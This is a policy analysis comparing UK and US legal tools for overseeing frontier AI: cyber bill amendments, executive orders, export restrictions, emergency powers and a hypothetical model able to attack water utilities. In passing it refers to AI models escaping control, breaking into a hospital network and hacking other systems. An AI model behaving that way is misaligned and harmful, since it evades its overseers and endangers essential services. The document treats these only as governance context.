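Frontier AI entered the bill late. In September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. On October 12, AI minister Narayan (2026) told Parliament in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government was considering how to have companies report near misses and how to protect essential services from models that escape control.

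A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that its purpose was to find out how such incidents happen and prevent more of them, and that later regulations would set the details. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

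Applying the inspection power to foreign developers is easy to justify, since American companies develop most of the models that British infrastructure uses, and a power limited to British developers would not cover the escapes of the past summer. The power's breadth is harder to defend. Officials could use it to find out why a model broke into a hospital's network, but companies need to know which incidents would trigger it and what officials may do with the model's confidential details.

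Some of the government's work needs no new law. Narayan reported that two pilot programs had used AI to find and address 1,352 software flaws in 18 departments, and announced an urgent extension. Officials are also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

### The argument over a British AI bill

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but its government has not introduced a bill to create them. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

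The Prime Minister's Office set out Burnham's plan on November 30 in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

There is a practical case for this order. Britain cannot stop a dangerous training run in California or Beijing, and a developer that disliked a British law could withhold its newest model from the country, including from utilities that wanted it for defense. Common principles could also spare companies conflicting national rules.

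But the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia and works by consensus, so any text is likely to be general and would not bind companies directly. Britain's current arrangements also depend on goodwill. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, but no statute entitles it to see a model. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain access" to models before release. He also said in the same statement that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess their own risks.

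An AI bill could legally require developers that sell their models in Britain to give that access. Lord Clement-Jones had already proposed giving the institute inspection and enforcement powers through the cyber bill. Using the cyber bill for AI would be quicker than starting a new one, but the Commons committee had examined the bill's clauses in February, eight months before the government tabled its amendment on AI incidents.

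## Statutes, regulations, orders and voluntary agreements compared

The British government saved time by adding AI incidents to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. American officials have also tended to use whichever power was most readily available. But the fastest instruments either bind few companies or leave courts little to review, and the more durable ones can take years to take effect at a water company.

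| | Statute | Regulation | Executive order | Emergency export restriction | Voluntary agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force over private operators | Binds them directly | Binds them within the limits Congress set | None by itself, because it instructs agencies | Binds the company that receives the letter | None |
| Time to first effect | Three months after signing for California's SB 53, but more than three years for the EU's infrastructure duties | Usually years, and more than four and a half so far for US incident reporting | Eight days for CISA's June directive to civilian agencies | Hours | Whenever a company chooses |
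| Durability | Until the legislature changes it or it expires | Until the agency replaces it or a court strikes it down | Until a president revokes it; Biden's lasted less than 15 months | Until Commerce lifts it, which took 18 days in June 2026 | Until a company leaves |
| Funding | Congress can provide new money | The agency's budget | Existing budgets | Existing budgets | Mostly the companies |
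| Court review | Mainly constitutional challenges | Broad, including the agency's procedure and reasoning | Mainly whether the president had the power | Narrow | Almost none |
| Secrecy | Public text | Public text and comments | Public order, but agencies may keep the details secret | Private letter | Public promises, but often private results |
| Ease of revision | Hard | Slow | Easy | Easy | Easy |

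These instruments overlap. Commerce could restrict Anthropic's models without public comment because Congress had exempted export controls from the usual procedure, and Congress could narrow that exemption. Orders often depend on statutes too. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that a court may have to decide how much power Congress gave the president and what the order does with it.

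### A model that can break into small water utilities

Suppose an American developer discovers on December 7, 2026, that its new model can break into the control systems of small water utilities. It plans to release the model 30 days later, on January 6, 2027. Many of the utilities serve 3,300 people or fewer, so Congress does not require them to assess their risks.

| Instrument | Who could act | Authority | Earliest date | Remedy |
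|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | The NSA, CISA and the Treasury, if the developer agrees | Executive Order 14409 | December 7 | Testing and early access for defenders, but no power to stop the release |
| White House accord | The developer's evaluator and board | The company's own promise | December 7 | The board can delay the release |
| Export restriction | Commerce | Export-control law | December 7 | A ban on foreign access, with criminal penalties |
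| Mandatory survey | Commerce | Defense Production Act | December 7, with answers weeks later | Information only |
| Emergency water order | The EPA | Safe Drinking Water Act | Once the EPA has evidence of a threat | Orders to utilities, which a court can enforce |
| New regulation | The EPA | Existing water laws | Probably long after January 6 | Penalties for utilities that disobey |
| State AI laws | California, New York and Illinois | State statutes | Now in California, January 1 in the others | Fines for breaking disclosure duties, but no power to stop the release |
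| Congressional oversight | House and Senate committees | Congress's power to investigate | December 7 for a letter, later for a subpoena | Testimony and documents |
| New federal law | Congress and the president | The Constitution | Before January 6 only with extraordinary speed | Whatever Congress enacts, including a ban |

If the government took all 30 days allowed for the voluntary review, trusted partners would receive the model on the day the developer had planned to release it to everyone. Utilities would gain time only if officials finished early or the developer postponed the launch. Meanwhile, CISA could urge utilities to change default passwords and take pump controls off the public internet, neither of which requires a frontier model.

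Commerce could act the same day, but its power fits the danger poorly. An export restriction would keep the model from foreigners but not from an American criminal, unless the developer switched it off for everyone, as Anthropic did. If Commerce used the same regulation as in June, it would also have to find a risk involving foreign military intelligence, even if its concern was a ransomware gang.

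The EPA has an emergency power to respond to a threatened or potential attack on a public water system of any size. It can use this power if people's health may be in imminent and substantial danger and state and local authorities have not acted. For example, it could order a utility to disconnect its pump controls from the internet. But an AI model's test results are weaker evidence of a threat than a known plot, and the EPA would have to reach thousands of utilities, some with no security staff. Using this power to stop a developer from launching a model would be new, and the developer would probably sue.

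A new rule for all water systems would take longer. Agencies can skip public comment in an emergency, but they still need a statute that covers the subject. In May 2021 the Transportation Security Administration issued binding cybersecurity instructions to pipeline companies within three weeks of a ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial Pipeline. It could move that fast because Congress had already given it emergency power over transportation security. Congress has not given the EPA comparable power to set security rules for the whole water sector.

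Any bill now before Congress will lapse on January 3, three days before the planned release. If the FRONTIER Act were already law, the commerce secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days, but probably only if the model could attack hundreds of utilities at once. The MONITOR Act would bar the developer from releasing the model without a license, so officials would not need to act before the launch date to prevent the release.

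### Pressure and negotiation

In practice, an official would probably begin by calling the developer. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) examines how such private contacts shape federal policy. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe how the White House canceled the May signing of Trump's order on frontier models about three hours before the ceremony, after David Sacks called the president. They argue that voluntary cooperation had become the most the administration would accept. They also warn that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a threat arrived and probably overreach.

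That warning looked prescient 17 days later, when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. According to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, the restriction apparently followed another phone call, from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. But it also showed that the administration would go well beyond voluntary cooperation. Trump had signed his order by then, but private bargaining continued, and later that month officials informally asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

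Developers have reasons to comply with requests they could legally refuse. *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) reported in May that the administration was using federal contracts to influence developers. A company that hopes to sell its models to the government may prefer to delay a launch rather than anger a customer that can also restrict its exports.

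Negotiation lets officials tailor a request to one model, keep a flaw secret until the developer fixes it, and drop the request when the danger passes. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might control AI models in use, finds that companies can sometimes agree on a common practice where their systems differ too much for a single statutory rule. But it notes that a voluntary agreement sets a minimum only for the companies that sign it.

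Some of the disadvantages fall on people outside the negotiations. A water utility cannot object to a deal it doesn't know about, and a court has little to review if the developer agrees. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the 2023 White House commitments, which officials and executives negotiated without public debate or authorization from Congress. It also argues that competition weakens such promises, because a company that spends less on safety can undercut the others.

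Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that stability will have to come from Congress, at least under this administration. A statute could require officials to record their requests and report them to Congress. It could not stop every phone call, but a developer that wanted to refuse a request could cite the statute.

### Is Congress too slow for AI?

Johnson reported that Representative Burlison objected to new AI rules, saying they could take two or three years "because Congress moves slowly." Developers move faster, releasing six models in a recent three-month period cited by Frazier and Rozenshtein.

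The federal incident reporting rule has taken even longer than Burlison's estimate. But Congress finished its part in March 2022, and the delay since then has come from the agency and the White House. Congress could avoid some of that delay by writing duties that take effect without a rule. For example, Senator Josh Hawley has suggested making developers criminally liable when their AI agents hack into other systems. Congress could do that by amending the hacking statute, and prosecutors could apply the change to later conduct without waiting for an agency.

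The record of state legislatures also suggests that lawmakers are not inherently too slow. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. Almost 150 of the 2025 bills became law. The comparison with Congress is imperfect because many of those bills dealt with narrow subjects such as deepfakes, and most state legislatures have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote hurdle. Still, California's law on frontier models took effect while Congress was debating whether it could write one in time.

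Burlison's argument still counts against detailed technical rules. But slow rulemaking is also a reason to start sooner, since waiting for the technology to settle would add to the delay Burlison describes.

### Learning from an order before passing a law

Another argument for executive action is that officials can try a policy and see how it works before Congress legislates. The think tank LawAI defends a broader version of this idea, which it calls "radical optionality." It wants governments to adopt policies that increase safety without hindering innovation much and that preserve their ability to make good decisions about advanced AI.

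An executive order may not last long enough for agencies to find out whether its measures work. Auditors found gaps in the agencies' first AI risk assessments under Biden's 2023 order, but Trump revoked the order before a second round could test a better template.

Lawmakers also need to see the results of experiments. Under the 2026 order, the NSA may learn a lot about which tests predict dangerous hacking abilities, but most members of Congress could not compare the results with those of other approaches. Officials could publish how many models they had tested, how long the reviews took and how often developers made changes, without revealing any test questions.

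So far, Congress may have learned at least as much from state laws. According to National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026), the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases. California's SB 53, in force since January, sets the same deadlines. The draft appeared two days after Trump signed his order, too soon for its drafters to have learned from how the order worked in practice.

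### How often presidents revoke orders

Executive orders are usually more durable than Biden's AI order was. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) examined nearly 6,500 orders from 1937 to January 2021. It found that presidents had never revoked 74 percent of the non-ceremonial orders. The average chance that an order would be revoked during the next presidential term was 11 percent.

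An order's chance of being revoked rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the other party, and by about 3 points if the party of the president who issued it had controlled Congress. Lowande and Poznansky built on Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), which linked the survival of orders to both their own features and later changes in the political climate.

Lowande and Poznansky's main addition was to ask whether a successor could undo an order's effects. They classified an order as hard to reverse if it released, moved, altered or assigned government property or staff. In one example, President Franklin Roosevelt set aside land in Nevada for target practice, and bombing left it unfit for most other uses. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these orders and 30 percent of the rest. Hard-to-reverse orders were a majority of orders until the early 1950s but have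 made up about one in five since the Reagan administration.

Trump's order on frontier models mostly sets up procedures, which a successor could easily end. Some of its results would last anyway. Patches would stay on utilities' computers, and flaws that Gold Eagle had made public would remain public. A successor who wanted to preserve more than that would need permanent staff and equipment paid for by Congress.

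The 74 percent figure has limits. Many of the orders it covers are obscure, unlike Biden's AI order, which the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal. It also counts an order as surviving until it is formally revoked, even if agencies have stopped following it. On the other hand, about 29 percent of the revoked orders were revoked by the president who had signed them, so many revocations may be updates rather than reversals by political opponents.

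### Whether reversals discourage compliance

Companies may be reluctant to spend money on meeting a requirement that could soon disappear. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of a 1992 order that made federal contractors tell employees they did not have to join a union. President Clinton reversed it in 1993, President George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and President Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Notices are cheap to replace, but an AI developer that built a secure testing facility to meet a requirement could not easily recover the cost if the requirement were reversed.

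Direct evidence about AI companies is scarce, and the closest example is a cybersecurity statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says that the statute's lapses and short renewals made it hard for companies to plan how to share information about cyber threats. This supports the claim that instability discourages investment, but it also shows that statutes don't always provide stability. The EU also postponed its AI duties by statute, which may have disappointed companies that had prepared for the original date.

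Overlapping laws can protect some of the investment. A developer that writes a safety plan for California will still need it if a president revokes a federal order for a similar plan. Small utilities have less of this protection. If a federal program that paid for their security software ended, a state law on AI developers would not replace that funding.

### What an independent tester would need

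Commerce created its testing center without a statute, which qualifies the Brennan Center's argument that only Congress can establish and fund an independent tester. But a future secretary could close the center just as easily.

Money is a more immediate problem. Axios' *AI+ Government* cites Kevin Frazier, now at the Cato Institute, who puts the center's operating budget at $15 million and says it needs $84 million a year to do the work in Trump's AI action plan. Even if Congress had passed the June draft of the Great American AI Act, lawmakers would still have had to fund the center in a spending bill. The center would also have to compete for staff, and Frazier says less than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government.

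Congress now has less power to make a tester independent of the president. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Trump could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, even though Congress had limited the reasons for removing them. Because the ruling rests on the principle that the president must control officials who exercise executive power, it threatens similar limits on removal at other regulators, probably including the commission that approves cybersecurity standards for the power grid.

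A testing body that could license models, write binding rules or fine developers would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could fire its head. The Supreme Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no such power from being fired. Congress might therefore be able to make a body more independent if it only tested models and published its findings. Congress could also place the testing body in the legislative branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, but the body could not then enforce its own recommendations.

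Congress could also protect a testing body from political pressure by funding it for several years at once, requiring it to publish its findings, and making the commerce secretary explain in writing any decision to overrule those findings. These measures would not stop a president from firing the head of the testing body, but they would make interference easier to see.

Private organizations could also evaluate models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses "regulatory markets," in which governments set the goals and license private regulators that compete to meet them. Presidents could not fire these regulators, but developers would be their customers and might choose the most lenient ones. The paper also examines registration for frontier models, which would fill a gap in the 2026 order because officials would know that a model exists before they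 decide whether to test it.

### Mixed designs

Congress can write a lasting duty into law and let an agency adjust the details. The July version of the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill do this only in part, because both restrict how an agency could adjust their computing thresholds. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold for powerful general-purpose models unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Congress could not copy that veto, because under *INS v. Chadha* (1983) it can overturn an executive decision only by passing a bill and presenting it to the president. Congress could instead let the agency raise or lower the threshold and require it to consider specific evidence, such as tests of a model's hacking abilities.

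Emergency powers need tighter limits. The Defense Production Act has had an expiry date since Congress passed it in 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The expiry date gave Congress a chance to remove powers it no longer wanted. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that in 1953 lawmakers renewed only three of the act's seven parts and let others expire, including the power to requisition property. Congress has reauthorized the act at least 53 times since 1950.

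The act also shows the danger of an expiry date. It lapsed for about ten months in 1990 and 1991, and again in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during the latest lapse, agencies could not issue new contracts that companies had to prioritize. If a power to suspend AI models lapsed in the same way, officials might lose it just as a dangerous model appeared. Trump invoked the act again on October 22, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend the act five years past its September 2026 expiry date and change some of its powers.

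Under other emergency laws, a president can keep a power in force unless Congress stops it. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama declared in 2015, and Congress would need a veto-proof majority to end it over a president's objection. The FRONTIER Act falls in between, because its suspensions would expire but the commerce secretary could renew the longer ones without Congress. Congress could let the secretary act alone at first and require its own approval for any suspension longer than, for example, six months.

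A mandatory report is useful only if it arrives in time, so the FRONTIER Act's three-day deadline for telling Congress about a suspension would be far more useful than Commerce's 180-day reports on export controls. Congress could strengthen the deadline by ending the suspension automatically if the report was late, although a clerical mistake could then put a dangerous model back online.

Lawmakers also need to decide which provisions should expire. An expiry date on the government's power to suspend a model would force officials to justify keeping that power. The legal protection for sharing information about cyber threats has less need of an expiry date, because it gives officials no power over companies. Congress could make that protection permanent and still review how agencies use the information.

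An expiry date might also help a bill become law. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any AI bill would still have to survive a veto from President Trump, who favors light regulation. He might find a two-year emergency power easier to sign than a permanent one. If he signed it in early 2027, it would come up for renewal around the time he left office.
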